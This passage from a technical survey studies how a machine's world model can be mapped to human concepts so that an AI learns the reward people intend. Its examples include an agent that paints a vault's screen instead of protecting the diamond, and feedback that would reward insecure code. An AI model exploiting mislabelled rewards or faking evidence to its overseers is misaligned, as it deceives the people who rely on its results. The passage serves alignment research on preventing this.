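where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. Lang and Forré call f the person's ontology. A "human belief model" consists of the features, f, b and any restrictions on w that the designer knows in advance. The designer observes the feedback and wants to know the true value of every history.

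Suppose people judge computer code by four features: security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. They review four blocks of code, and their beliefs about these features, in that order, are (0,1,0,1), (0,0,1,1), (0,3,0,2) and (0,0,0,1). The last block contains a vulnerability that they missed. Since they never believe a vulnerability is present, their feedback would be the same whatever weight they put on vulnerabilities. An AI trained on this feedback could end up with a reward for writing insecure code.

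Lang and Forré show that adding a block with a vulnerability that people notice, so that their beliefs are (1,0,0,1), can fix this. Suppose people score this block −3 and the one with the hidden vulnerability 2. Their beliefs about the two blocks differ only in the vulnerability, so its weight must be −5. The designer can then work out that the block with the hidden vulnerability should also score −3, although people gave it 2 and may never find out why that was wrong.

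A belief model is "complete" if the feedback determines the true value of every possible history. When the designer knows nothing about w in advance, the model is complete exactly when every possible f(h) is a weighted sum of the lists b(o). People must sometimes notice each kind of problem, but they don't have to judge every case correctly.

Nobody has an exact list of the features in a person's head, so Lang and Forré require only a model that "covers" the person's true belief model. A model covers the true one if, for every set of weights w the person might have, it has some weights of its own that give the same value to every history and the same feedback on every observation. They prove that if the covering model is also complete, any of its weights that fit the feedback give the true value of every history.

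The covering model can use the machine's features. Write f̂(h) for the machine's features of a history, and b̂(o) for a description, in those same features, of what a person believes. A linear ontology translation is a linear function Ψ that turns the machine's features into the person's, so that Ψ(f̂(h)) = f(h) for every history. If also Ψ(b̂(o)) = b(o) for every observation, then

feedback on o = w · Ψ(b̂(o)) = ŵ · b̂(o)

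true value of h = w · Ψ(f̂(h)) = ŵ · f̂(h),

with the same weights ŵ in both lines, because Ψ is linear. The designer fits ŵ to the feedback and applies it to what actually happened. Ψ has to exist, but nobody has to find it.

This requires less than ontology identification seemed to require. It also doesn't use the transition condition, because the features may describe whole histories and don't have to predict one another. But covering has a drawback, as the earlier example of the vault with a screen and no guard shows.

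Suppose a person cares only about the diamond and believes whatever the screen shows. The person's own model has one feature, the diamond, so feedback of 1 for a picture and 0 for a blank screen gives it a weight of 1, and the model is complete. If the covering model has two features, the diamond and the picture, then the person believes both are present after seeing a picture, so b̂ = (1,1), and neither after seeing a blank screen, so b̂ = (0,0). The feedback now fixes only the sum of the two weights, so it fits valuing only the diamond or only the picture. To separate these, the designer needs feedback from someone who knows that the screen is painted and the vault is empty, so that b̂ = (0,1). Lang and Forré prove that a covering model always leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true model.

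Prior knowledge can remove ambiguity too. In one of their examples, a person watches a hand press a button on a two-by-two grid, but sees the grid only from below, so some positions look the same. The designer knows that only pressing can earn a reward. If the designer also assumes that rotating or mirroring the scene doesn't change its value, the feedback determines the true values. Without this assumption, the designer couldn't rule out a reward of +1 for pressing in one position and −1 for pressing in its mirror image, because the two would cancel out in the feedback.

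The main difficulty is getting b̂, the description of people's beliefs in the machine's own features. Lang and Forré suggest taking f̂ from the internal activity of a very capable AI model. For b̂, they suggest prompting or fine-tuning that model to read an observation as a typical human evaluator would, or using an earlier, less capable version that might have the same blind spots as people. They call this the most speculative part of the proposal, since a model that imitates a person in its answers may not do so in its internal activity. The problem is simpler when the observation lacks information that even a cleverer observer couldn't recover, because the designer can then show the model only what people saw. The paper is theoretical and doesn't test any of these options.

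Its theorems also assume that the translation is exact, and the paper leaves an approximate theory to future work. No real map will be exactly right, so the size and location of its errors matter.

### A reward that is slightly wrong everywhere

Suppose the lifted reward R̂ is within ε of the reward people intended, R, in every state, and that the agent has the right transition probabilities and finds the best policy for R̂. How much of the intended reward can the agent lose by following that policy?

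Take any policy and compare its returns under the two rewards. They differ by at most ε at each step, so in total by at most

ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1−γ).

Write V for a return under R and V̂ for a return under R̂. Let π be the best policy for R, and π̂ the best policy for R̂. Then

V(π) ≤ V̂(π) + ε/(1−γ) ≤ V̂(π̂) + ε/(1−γ) ≤ V(π̂) + 2ε/(1−γ).

The middle step holds because π̂ is the best policy for R̂, and the other two steps use the bound just derived. The loss is therefore at most 2ε/(1−γ). With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the highest possible return is 100, so an error of 0.01 in every state lowers the return by at most 2.

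The loss can be this large. Suppose the agent chooses between staying forever in a state worth 0.51 and staying forever in one worth 0.49, and the map makes both look worth 0.50. If the agent picks the worse one, it loses 0.02 per step, or 2 in total. Most designers would still be very happy with a map this good.

### One wrong state in a million

Any error in a yes-or-no map is large. If the map labels an empty vault "diamond", the reward there is wrong by 1, so ε = 1 and the limit on the loss is 200. This limit is useless because the highest return is 100.

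Suppose a model has a million states and a map is right about all but one of them. In that state the diamond is gone, but the map labels it "diamond". Keeping a real diamond safe reduces the reward by 0.01 per step, so the plan that protects the diamond returns 99. If the agent can enter the mislabelled state at the first step and stay there without that penalty, it expects a return of 100. It goes there, and the true return is 0, which is 99 less than the designer could have had. The map is 99.9999% accurate, and a test on 10,000 states chosen at random would have only about a 1% chance of including the bad one.

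A reward error in a state matters in proportion to the time the agent spends there. An agent that spent equal time in each of the million states would lose about 0.0001 of its return to this error. But an agent that optimizes the lifted reward goes to the states where that reward is highest, including states where it is high by mistake.

This is why *A sketch of a value learning sovereign* claims that the map must work across nearly all state sequences. Even one exception may mislead the AI. People would not catch the mistake by translating the plan's predicted outcome into their own terms and reading it, because the translation would use the same φ and say that the diamond is safe. Such a review could catch a mistake about what people value, but the post considers mistakes in the map more likely.

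However, the danger depends less on how many states a map mislabels than on whether the agent can reach those states and whether the map makes them look better than they are. In the original four-state vault, suppose that restoring the diamond subtracts 0.5 from the reward, painting the screen subtracts 0.1, γ is 0.9, and the agent starts with an empty vault and a blank screen. The "diamond in both places" map and the "diamond in at least one place" map each mislabel one state. With the "both places" map, the agent restores the diamond and gets the best possible return of 9.5. With the "at least one place" map, it paints the screen and gets −0.1. The "both places" map mislabels only the vault with a diamond and a blank screen, which it labels "no", and the agent never reaches that state.

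Errors in the other direction, where R̂ is never higher than R, are much safer. Any plan's true return is then at least its predicted return, so a plan with a predicted return of 95 gives at least 95. The agent may miss good opportunities, but it can't choose a disastrous plan because it overestimated the return. This supports the standard that some respondents to ARC's report chose, under which a map may wrongly return "no" but may never wrongly return "yes".

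An agent could also keep several candidate maps and act cautiously. The sovereign post points out that uncertainty about the map becomes uncertainty about the utility function, and considers a rule under which the agent accepts only plans that do at least as well as shutting down under every candidate. In the vault, if waiting counts as shutting down and the candidates are the diamond map and the screen map, the rule rejects painting, which returns 9.9 under the screen map but −0.1 under the diamond map, while waiting returns 0 under both. The rule allows restoring, which returns 9.5 under both, so the agent does the right thing without knowing which map is correct.

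This works only if the candidates include the correct map and not too many absurd ones. If they also include a reversed map that labels an empty vault "diamond", waiting returns 10 under that map and restoring returns −0.5. The rule then rejects restoring as well, so the agent can do nothing useful. Reliable human predictions would help, since the prediction "restoring leads to a diamond" is enough to eliminate the reversed map. According to the post, some variant of the rule may work, but it has problems.

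### Bounds for approximate abstraction

Reinforcement learning already has theorems about maps that are approximately right. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* bounds the value lost when an agent plans in the coarse model and follows the resulting policy in the ground model. In these bounds, rewards lie between 0 and 1, n is the number of ground states and m is the number of actions.

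| What grouped states must share, to within ε | Most value the agent can lose |
| --- | --- |
| Optimal value Q* of every action | 2ε/(1−γ)² |
| Reward of every action, and its probability of reaching each coarse state | 2ε(1 + γ(n−1))/(1−γ)³ |
| Each action's share of the total of the Q* values | 2ε(m/(1−γ) + k)/(1−γ)² |
| Each action's share of the total of the exponentials of the Q* values | 2ε(m/(1−γ) + εk + k)/(1−γ)² |

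In the last two rows, the totals for grouped states may differ by at most k times ε. The proof for the exponentials replaces eˣ with 1 + x, which is accurate only when x is close to zero, so the limit it derives is less well supported.

The limit in the top row has one more factor of 1/(1−γ) than the limit for a slightly wrong reward. Its proof first shows that the coarse model's values are within ε/(1−γ) of the true ones, so an agent that relies on them can choose an action that is worse than the best one by up to 2ε/(1−γ). The agent can do this at every step, and adding up the losses over time gives the extra factor.

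When the agent plans far ahead, these limits are useful only if ε is very small. With γ = 0.99, values can be as high as 100, but the Q* values of grouped states must agree to within 0.0001 to keep the loss below 2. At ε = 0.005, the limit reaches 100, the highest possible value, and so guarantees nothing. Under the second row of the table, the approximate version of bisimulation, a world with 1,000 states needs an ε of about one in a billion for a loss of 2.

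A different way of measuring errors gives a better result. Jiang, Kulesza and Singh (2015), in *Abstraction Selection in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compare each ground state with the coarse model and add up the errors in its transition probabilities over all coarse states. If the total is at most ε_T, the error in the reward is at most ε_R and the highest reward is R_max, then with unlimited data the loss is at most

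[2/(1−γ)²] × [ε_R + γ R_max ε_T / (2(1−γ))].

This has no factor for the number of ground states. Limited data adds another term, which is smaller for coarser maps because an agent learns about a few large groups faster than about many small ones. A somewhat wrong map can then be the better choice.

We can apply this limit to the guarded vault. Suppose that when the agent waits while the guard is asleep, the thief succeeds with probability p instead of always, and let γ = 0.99. With equal weights, the diamond map now violates the transition condition by ε_T = p, and ε_R = p/2. Adding 0.6 to every reward makes them all non-negative without changing the best plan, so R_max = 1.6. The limit is then about 1.6 million times p, so it reaches the largest possible loss, 160, when p is about one in ten thousand.

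But at that level of risk, the agent that plans with the diamond map loses nothing. The best plan in the full model is also to let the guard sleep and replace the diamond in the rare cases when the thief takes it, because waking the guard loses more reward than the thefts do. The limit is set for the worst case over all possible worlds, and this world is far from the worst. A map can therefore fail the theorem's standard for the approximate condition and still be harmless, even for planning.

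The experiments in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* suggest the same. With γ = 0.95, the bound on value loss from merging states with similar Q* values becomes useless at ε = 0.025. In a taxi problem with 626 states, the agent lost no value until ε passed roughly that point, after which performance fell sharply. The paper attributes the fall to the all-or-nothing goal, because the agent earns no reward once the map loses a distinction needed to deliver the passengers. In a world with random transitions, where many policies are almost optimal, value declined smoothly. The paper presents its conditions as sufficient for a bounded loss and leaves open which conditions are necessary.

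All these theorems measure the loss in terms of the ground reward. They cover the harm from treating unlike states as alike, but not the harm from a reward that refers to the wrong thing. To include both, suppose the agent's policy falls short of the best one by at most L under the lifted reward, and the lifted reward is wrong by at most ε. Adding L to the earlier chain of inequalities gives

total loss ≤ L + 2ε/(1−γ).

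Abstraction theory can make L small. In the original vault, the screen map satisfies the transition condition exactly, so L = 0. But it mislabels an empty vault with a painted screen, so ε = 1, and the agent gets −0.1 instead of 9.5.

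## Can the map be computed by comparing two models?

The results so far start with a proposed map and either test it or limit the harm it can do. If people write down their model of the world as well as their goal, a computer could instead search for the map that best fits their model to the machine's, without anyone having to recognise any states in the machine's model.

### Matching two finite models

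De Blanc proposed a method of this kind in the paper that introduced ontological crises. An agent has an old model and a new one that it now considers more accurate. Its programmers understood the old model's states when they assigned utilities to them. Both models have finitely many hidden states, and each observation depends only on the current hidden state. The models must use the same actions and observations, which De Blanc calls motor symbols and sensor symbols, but they can have different numbers of hidden states with unrelated names.

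The method looks for a map φ from new states to old ones, so that each new state s inherits the utility U(φ(s)). This map is stochastic, which means it can divide a new state among several old ones. The new state then inherits their average utility. De Blanc sets three requirements:

1. φ should depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how anyone labelled the states.
2. If the models are isomorphic (identical except for their labels), φ should match each state with its counterpart.
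3. If the models are nearly isomorphic, φ should nearly do this.

De Blanc adds a second map, ψ, from old states to new ones, and looks for a pair of maps that lets each model stand in for the other. To predict what an action does in a new state, the agent can use the new model directly. It can also translate the state into the old model, make the prediction there and translate the answer back. The two answers should be close. Write T₀ and T₁ for the transition probabilities of the old and new models under an action, and A₀ and A₁ for their sensor probabilities. Reading each product from right to left, the aims are

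ψT₀φ ≈ T₁ and φT₁ψ ≈ T₀, for every action,

A₀φ ≈ A₁ and A₁ψ ≈ A₀.

The penalty for a mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log₂(p/q), where p is an outcome's probability according to the model itself and q is its probability according to the translated prediction. A perfect prediction has a penalty of 0. If one outcome has p = 1, the penalty is log₂(1/q), which is 1 bit when q = 1/2 and infinite when q = 0. The method adds the penalties for every state, action and sensor prediction, then chooses the φ and ψ with the lowest total.

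### A corridor that is longer than expected

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five places.

De Blanc ran a hill-climbing program, which improves a guess in small steps, ten times from random starting points. The runs ended in several different local optima. The best one gave this φ:

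| New place | Old place 1 | Old place 2 | Old place 3 | Old place 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.503 | 0.496 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The new ends map to the corresponding old ends, and the new middle place is divided almost equally between the two old middle places. The agent's utility is therefore 1 at the new right end and 0 everywhere else, as most people would expect. If the goal had been to stand in old place 3, the utility would be 1 in new place 4 and 0.496 in new place 3, so the agent would go to new place 4.

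The fit is far from perfect, because no map can make four places behave exactly like five. Suppose the agent moves right from new place 2 to new place 3. In the old model, this is a move from place 2 to place 3. The published ψ translates old place 3 back as new place 4 with probability 0.715 and as new place 3 with probability only 0.283, so the penalty for this prediction is log₂(1/0.283), or about 1.8 bits. When translated to the old model and back, the new middle place comes back as itself only 28% of the time. De Blanc's remark that this round trip nearly recovers a state is true of the ends but not of the middle.

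The corridor is also an easy case in two ways. The agent can see when it is at the right end, so the sensor terms alone strongly favor matching the two right ends. The "correct" answer also relies on an intuition about what the programmers wanted. In the old corridor, the right end was also the place three steps from the left end. If that was why they chose it, the agent should now stand in new place 4, an answer that de Blanc considers only by "stretching plausibility". The utilities assigned to states don't include the programmers' reasons, so no comparison of the two models could recover them.

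### The vault and what people believe about it

We can apply the same method to the original vault, with a screen and no guard. The sensor symbol is the picture on the screen, and the motor symbols are the four actions. Suppose first that people write down a full and correct model with all four states, and the machine has learned the same model without the names.

Only one map then has a penalty of zero. Because waiting changes nothing in either model, translating a state and translating it back must recover it, so the map pairs the states one to one. Restoring always leads to (1,1) and neglecting always leads to (0,0), so the map must send these two states to their counterparts. The remaining states, (1,0) and (0,1), have different pictures on the screen, which determine their counterparts. The method therefore finds all four states without any labels, and people can get the diamond map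 from their own model. The transition condition alone allowed four two-group maps in this world, three of them wrong.

But people had to describe the tampering correctly before the comparison began. Suppose instead that their model has only two states, "diamond" and "no diamond", and assumes that the screen shows a diamond exactly when the vault contains one. Under the diamond map, the machine's state (0,1) translates as "no diamond", so people's model predicts a blank screen. The screen actually shows a diamond, so the penalty is infinite. The screen map predicts every picture correctly. If people also believe that painting brings a diamond, all of the screen map's penalties are finite, and the method chooses it over the correct map. The screen map is ARC's human simulator again, and the method chooses it without using any labelled examples.

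This changes if people's model includes a small chance that the screen is wrong and correctly predicts that painting doesn't affect the diamond. The diamond map then has a finite penalty. The screen map's penalty becomes infinite, because painting in (1,0) changes the picture, while people's model predicts no change of state. The best stochastic map could still be a blend of the two.

### States that structure cannot separate

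De Blanc's first requirement puts a limit on any method of this kind, however good its measure of fit. Suppose the new model has a symmetry σ, a way of swapping some of its states that leaves every transition and sensor probability as it was. Relabel the states by σ. Since φ depends only on structure, the map for the relabelled model must treat σ(s) as the old map treated s. But the relabelled model has exactly the same probabilities as before, so the method must also return exactly the same map. Therefore

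φ(σ(s)) = φ(s), and so U(φ(σ(s))) = U(φ(s)).

A method that transfers utilities using structure alone always assigns the same utility to two states that a symmetry swaps, even if people value them differently.

For example, a vault might contain either a diamond or a glass copy. One action replaces whichever is there with the other, waiting changes nothing, and the sensor readings are the same for both. Swapping the names "diamond" and "glass" leaves this model unchanged. If people's model has the same two states, a method that meets the first requirement must map each of the machine's states half to "diamond" and half to "glass". A utility of 1 for the diamond and 0 for the glass then becomes 1/2 for both, so the agent has no preference about which one it guards.

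The first two requirements also contradict each other here. People's model and the machine's are isomorphic, so a map that meets the second requirement must either match diamond with diamond and glass with glass, or swap them. Either map treats the two states differently, which violates the first requirement. De Blanc's program would avoid the contradiction by choosing between the maps at random, because both have a penalty of zero and its random starting point would decide which one it finds. The agent might therefore end up guarding the glass.

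One reliable label would show which is diamond and which is glass. So would a test that separates them, if both models include it. A weak test helps less. Suppose tapping visibly cracks a diamond 1% of the time and a glass copy 2% of the time. Matching them the wrong way round then adds only about 0.005 bits to the penalty for each such prediction, compared with 1.8 bits for a single move in the corridor. Hill climbing that often stops at local optima could easily miss such a small difference. If people had the two cracking rates reversed, the best match would be the wrong one.

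Exact symmetries may be rare in a detailed model of the real world, because almost any two things differ measurably. They are more likely when a goal refers to one of several similar things, such as the original of a document rather than its copy. A larger practical obstacle is that the method needs every probability in both models. If each model has ten yes-or-no features, φ and ψ each have about a million entries. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large ontologies, and leaves open what to do when the sensors or motors change or the models use time steps of different lengths.

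### Concepts that other models must contain

A designer may not need to match whole models, since a goal usually refers to only a few things. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) studies single concepts. Philosophers have long worried that two models can make the same predictions yet work completely differently inside. The paper looks for concepts that must carry over from one model to the other despite such differences.

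The concepts are latent variables, quantities that an agent doesn't observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe. Two agents, Alice and Bob, each have a probabilistic model of at least two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. The theory uses three conditions:

- Agreement on observables: Alice's and Bob's models give the same probabilities to every combination of X₁ and X₂.
- Mediation: once we fix the value of the latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so the latent explains everything that connects them.
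- Redundancy: X₁ alone determines the value of the latent, and so does X₂ alone.

A natural latent satisfies both mediation and redundancy. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium nearly does. We can estimate it precisely from any moderately large chunk of the gas, and once we know it, examining one chunk gives us almost no further information about another chunk far away.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's latent is natural, the agents agree on the observables, and Bob's latent satisfies mediation, then Alice's latent is a function of Bob's. The proof is short in the exact case. By redundancy, Alice's latent equals both f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are independent given any value of Bob's latent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. But they are always equal, and independent quantities that are always equal must be constant, so Alice's latent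 can take only one value for that value of Bob's.

The converse also holds if Alice's latent satisfies mediation. Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent, since X₁ and X₂ are trivially independent given X₁. If Alice's latent is a function of every latent Bob might use, it must be a function of X₁ and, by the same argument, of X₂, so it satisfies redundancy. Natural latents are therefore the only mediating latents with a guaranteed translation into every such model. Condensation, a related theory of shared concepts, extends this kind of agreement to models with many latents at several levels.

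If Alice is a person and Bob is a machine, the function from Bob's latent to Alice's goes from machine to person, as the abstraction map φ does. The theorem gives conditions under which a map exists, even if the machine's internal format has nothing in common with ours.

### Which observations count

The theorem applies to the vault if we choose the observations well. Let X₁ and X₂ be the reports of two inspectors who open the vault on the same day and never make mistakes. Either report determines whether the diamond is there, and once we know that, neither report helps to predict the other, so the diamond's presence is a natural latent. A machine that tracks only the picture on the screen can't satisfy mediation, because the screen may be wrong, and one inspector's report would then still help to predict the other's. So if the machine's latent explains why the reports agree, it must contain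 the information about whether the diamond is there.

If X₁ and X₂ are instead two looks at the same screen, the natural latent is the picture. The theorem then guarantees that the machine's latent determines the picture, but not that it determines the diamond, because a look at the screen doesn't always reveal the diamond.

Allowing for small errors makes this worse. Suppose the vault contains a diamond half the time and the screen is wrong in one case in a thousand, whatever it shows. A look at the screen then leaves only about 0.011 bits of uncertainty about the diamond, so the diamond is nearly a natural latent over two looks. Under the approximate version of the theorem, the machine's latent determines Alice's up to the mediation error of the machine's latent plus twice the redundancy error of Alice's, or 0.023 bits here. A machine that tracks only the picture satisfies this bound. The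 "translation" is then the screen map, which is wrong exactly when the screen is. The theorem's errors are averages over what usually happens, but an agent that benefits from painting the screen would make screen errors common.

The theorem also leaves the function unspecified. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents still have to work out which words refer to natural latents over which parts of the world. The proof does suggest a procedure for a designer who can run the machine's model forwards. The designer would fix the machine's latent, generate the report an inspector would write, and read the answer from it. But this requires the model to produce reports that people can read, and it works only for concepts that a single report can settle.

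It is hard to name two separate observations that would each reveal how much autonomy someone has, and the same may be true of many other things people value. The theorem does not show that autonomy, or any other valued concept, is natural over some pair of observations. For a diamond, the theorem does make the question more manageable, because designers can ask which inspections would settle it and whether the machine predicts their results well.

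### When agreement is not exact

Real inspectors make mistakes, and even a little noise rules out an exact natural latent. *Two Classical Answers to "What do Two Variables Share?"* (2026) gives the example of a fair coin flip and a copy of it that has a 1% chance of being replaced by a fresh flip. The two still share 0.955 bits of information. But every combination of values is now possible, so any f₁ and f₂ that always agree must be constant. The only concept that both sides can determine with certainty therefore carries no information.

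A follow-up post, *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026), calculates how small the errors can be for two noisy views with normal (bell-curve) distributions. It uses a looser form of redundancy, in which the second view must add no information about the latent once we have the first. If the latent explains all the agreement between the views, the second view always adds some information, and the amount approaches half a bit as the views become almost identical. Similarly, if two people each roll the same biased die the same number of times, the second person's rolls halve the variance of the estimated bias, which adds half a bit of information however many times the first person rolled.

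This is less serious than it may seem, because after a million rolls the estimate is already so precise that making it 1.4 times more precise rarely matters. The gap between the looser and stricter forms of redundancy is also closing. *Redux: (∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2026) gives a new proof that if an approximate latent of the looser kind exists, so does one of the stricter kind. An earlier proof contained an error.

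Small disagreements about the observables are a more serious problem. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) describes two agents considering a channel that takes in a million random bits and outputs a million bits. One agent is almost certain that the output copies the input, and the other that it is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's theory a probability of about one in 2⁵⁰. By the Kullback–Leibler measure, their predictions differ by only about 50 bits, which is tiny compared with a million. Yet the first agent's natural latent is the whole million-bit message, while the second agent's is empty. This rules out a general theorem that agents with nearly the same predictions, by this measure, have nearly the same natural latents.

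The post offers a partial fix. One particular way of constructing latents does limit the difference, although the limit grows with the number of variables. Commenters also questioned whether the example should worry anyone. The two agents have radically different beliefs about the channel, and one commenter doubted that agents trained on slightly different data would differ in this way.

That is fair for most subjects, but tampering may be an exception. People may think an inspection is almost impossible to fake, while a capable machine has worked out how to do it. The people and the machine would make nearly identical predictions about ordinary days, but they would disagree about what two matching reports show, which is what the designer needs to translate.

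### Carrying a map to a new representation

Suppose designers find a correct map for one model and then retrain the model. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) prove which changes of representation are guaranteed to keep such a map usable. They divide the representation into blocks of numbers, with one human concept computed from each block. They require that setting a whole block to fixed values has the same effect as setting its concept in a simpler causal model.

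The guarantee covers any reversible change within a block, however complicated, followed by any reordering of numbers that have the same range of possible values. No larger class of changes has the guarantee, because one of the maps it must cover keeps the full contents of every block. If that map survives a change of representation, each old block must be computable from a single new block. Since the change is reversible, this correspondence must be one to one, so the change is of the kind described above.

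Mixing blocks can break a map even when no information is lost. Suppose one number, x₁, records whether the vault contains a diamond, and another, x₂, records whether the screen shows one. A new representation stores y₁ = x₁ XOR x₂, which is 1 when the two differ, and y₂ = x₂. Recovering x₁ now takes both y₁ and y₂, and recovering x₂ also takes y₂, so the two concepts no longer have separate blocks. Interventions change too. Removing the diamond used to mean setting x₁ to 0, but now it means setting y₁ to the current value of y₂, which can be 0 or 1.

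A particular map can keep working after mixing by luck. If a concept depends only on whether two numbers in its block differ, a new representation could flip both whenever some number in another block is 1, and they would still differ in exactly the same cases. The theorem is about what designers can rely on for every map built on the blocks, without checking each one.

The guarantee assumes that designers update the map along with the representation. If the retrained model records a diamond as 0 instead of 1, the change is within the permitted class, but designers who kept using the old map would label every empty vault "diamond". To update the map, designers need to know how the new representation relates to the old one.

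Zaghw and colleagues estimate this relation from data in a small experiment with artificial observations. Each observation is a list of ten numbers generated from four hidden factors, two of which serve as concepts. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, reduces each observation to two blocks of two numbers. They trained one reference network and ten others, and used labelled examples to find which block of the reference network held which concept. For each of the other networks, they used no labels, but ran it on the same observations as the reference network and fitted a map between the two networks' blocks.

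Six of the ten networks reconstructed their inputs poorly, and the researchers excluded them using a threshold they had set beforehand. In the other four, they transferred edits from the reference network, such as setting the first concept to a new value and leaving the rest unchanged. They compared the results with the observations the true generating process would have produced. The average squared error was at most 1.2% of the variance, compared with about 0.8% for plain reconstruction. The setting was favourable because the networks' architecture matched the way the data was generated. The theorem itself requires someone to supply the blocks and an exact map.

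Even so, this would save work for designers who have to find the diamond again after every update. They would label data once, then transfer the map by running the old and new models on the same inputs. Those inputs would have to include cases where the screen is wrong, because otherwise the fitted map could still track the picture instead of the diamond. But nobody would have to label those cases, because the old map already distinguishes the two.

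## Can the map be learned from experience?

Part of state abstraction theory studies how to find the map, either by computing it from a known ground model or by learning it from an agent's experience, so the theory doesn't always take the map as given. But these methods all need some other input, such as a reward or a stream of observations, and that input determines which states are grouped together.

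### The cost of computing the groups

Dean and Givan's algorithm splits an initial partition until every group satisfies the transition condition. It is fast when somebody can write out the whole model. If the final partition has k groups, Dean and Givan show that the number of splits grows in proportion to k and the number of checks in proportion to k². For a model stored as a full list of transitions, *Splitter Orderings for Probabilistic Bisimulation* (2023) gives a running time of order

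|M| log |S| + |M| log |A|,

where |M| is the size of the model, |S| the number of states and |A| the number of actions. The base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20, so even with a million states the computation takes only a modest multiple of the time needed to read the model.

Designers rarely list every state of a large model. They are more likely to describe the world by its features and give a rule for how each one changes. A hundred yes-or-no features might need only a few pages of rules, but they define about 10³⁰ states. *An Analytic Characterization of Model Minimization in Factored Markov Decision Processes* (Guo and Leong, 2010) gives a small example in which a robot fetches coffee and tries to stay dry. The six features are where the robot is, whether it is wet, whether it has an umbrella, whether it is raining, whether the robot has coffee, and whether the user has coffee. Together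 they define 64 states. The reward depends only on whether the user has coffee and whether the robot is dry, so the algorithm starts with four groups. It then has to divide the dry states by rain and umbrella, which affect whether the robot will get wet. It doesn't have to divide the wet states this way, because a wet robot stays wet.

Dean and Givan prove that finding the coarsest partition from a compact description like this is NP-hard, even when the partition itself has a short description. The hard part is keeping the descriptions of the groups as simple as possible. An algorithm can avoid this difficulty by accepting longer descriptions, or by only keeping or dropping whole features. Guo and Leong start by tracing influences backwards from the reward and dropping every feature that never affects it. This step takes little computation, but it would keep the umbrella feature for wet robots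 as well as dry ones.

Approximate versions are harder. Even-Dar and Mansour (2003) prove in *Approximate Equivalence of Markov Decision Processes* that finding the smallest model equivalent to within ε is NP-hard, even when the original is a full table, whereas they can decide in polynomial time whether two models are exactly equivalent. *The Complexity of Model Aggregation* reports that for compactly described models, even checking a proposed approximate partition is complete for coNP^PP, a class believed to be much harder than NP. These results count against using the approximate transition condition as a quick filter on candidate maps, but they concern the worst case, and a particular model may be much easier.

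### What happens without a reward

Suppose the designer has no reward to start from and gives every state the same one. A single group containing every ground state satisfies the transition condition, because the agent can never leave it, and the reward condition, because all the rewards are equal. This is the coarsest bisimulation, since no partition is coarser. The algorithm therefore returns a model with only one state, which can't be used to recover the missing reward.

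A learning agent usually has to predict its observations too, which prevents the collapse but doesn't necessarily make the agent track the diamond. In the original vault, with a screen and no guard, the algorithm returns the screen map if it starts by separating states that show different pictures. No future picture on the screen depends on whether the vault contains a diamond, so an agent can predict every picture perfectly without tracking the diamond.

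We can now add a fifth action, "check", which makes the screen show what is really in the vault. It leads from both diamond states to (1,1) and from both empty-vault states to (0,0).

| What the groups must preserve | Coarsest groups in the vault |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing (constant reward) | All four states together |
| Pictures, without "check" | Diamond on the screen; no diamond on the screen |
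| Pictures, with "check" | Four separate states |
| A reward for the diamond, with or without "check" | Diamond in the vault; empty vault |

With "check" available, two states that show the same picture now can lead to different pictures later, so the algorithm separates all four states without any reward. A designer can then build the diamond map, which the algorithm doesn't output, by joining the four groups into two pairs.

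*Equivalence Relations in Fully and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* studies a way of grouping states that depends only on observations. Two states are equivalent if, for every sequence of actions, both give the same probability of every sequence of observations. How this equivalence compares with bisimulation depends on how much of the state is hidden and in what way.

*The Myhill–Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction* (Nixon, 2026) adds limits on the observer. It fixes a class of controllers with limited memory and a limited number of steps, then merges all histories that no controller in the class can tell apart. The resulting model is the smallest one that preserves everything these controllers could observe, and it is unique except for the names of its states. If the controllers can use a clock, the model also preserves the value of any goal that depends only on what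 the agent sees and does.

Nixon gives only an approximate guarantee for goals about hidden states. Suppose the histories in each group differ by at most ε in their predicted observations, and the reward changes by at most L for each unit of difference. Then the error in a policy's value over T steps is at most LTε. Nixon applies this to a standard problem in which a tiger is behind one of two doors. The reward is −1 for listening for the tiger, 10 for opening the safe door and −100 for opening the other. L could be as large as the whole range of rewards, 110, and Nixon calls the bound vacuous here. A goal about a diamond behind a screen also depends on a hidden state.

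### Testing which features matter

An agent without a model can still try to work out which features it can ignore. Jong and Stone call a feature irrelevant in a given state if some action is optimal there whatever value the feature has. To test this, they run Q-learning from scratch 25 times and treat each action's learned value as a random quantity. They then use a standard statistical test to compare each action with its alternatives for every value of the feature. If every action is significantly worse in at least one comparison, at the 5% level, they conclude that the feature matters.

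Jong and Stone's main example is a taxi that picks up a passenger and drives to a destination, in a world with 500 states. Their test correctly found that the destination doesn't matter while the passenger is still waiting. But each run took about 75,000 steps, and the runs together took nearly 1.9 million, far more than learning the task once. Jong and Stone justify the extra steps by reusing the results in similar tasks. They also describe a method that needs less data but more computation. It estimates how likely various transition probabilities are, samples possible worlds from that estimate, and solves each one.

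Merging states can be unsafe even when the feature that distinguishes them is irrelevant to the best action, as the two rooms with different prizes showed. Jong and Stone therefore drop the feature only inside an "option", a routine that the agent can choose to follow for several steps. If ignoring the feature leads to bad results, the agent learns not to choose that option.

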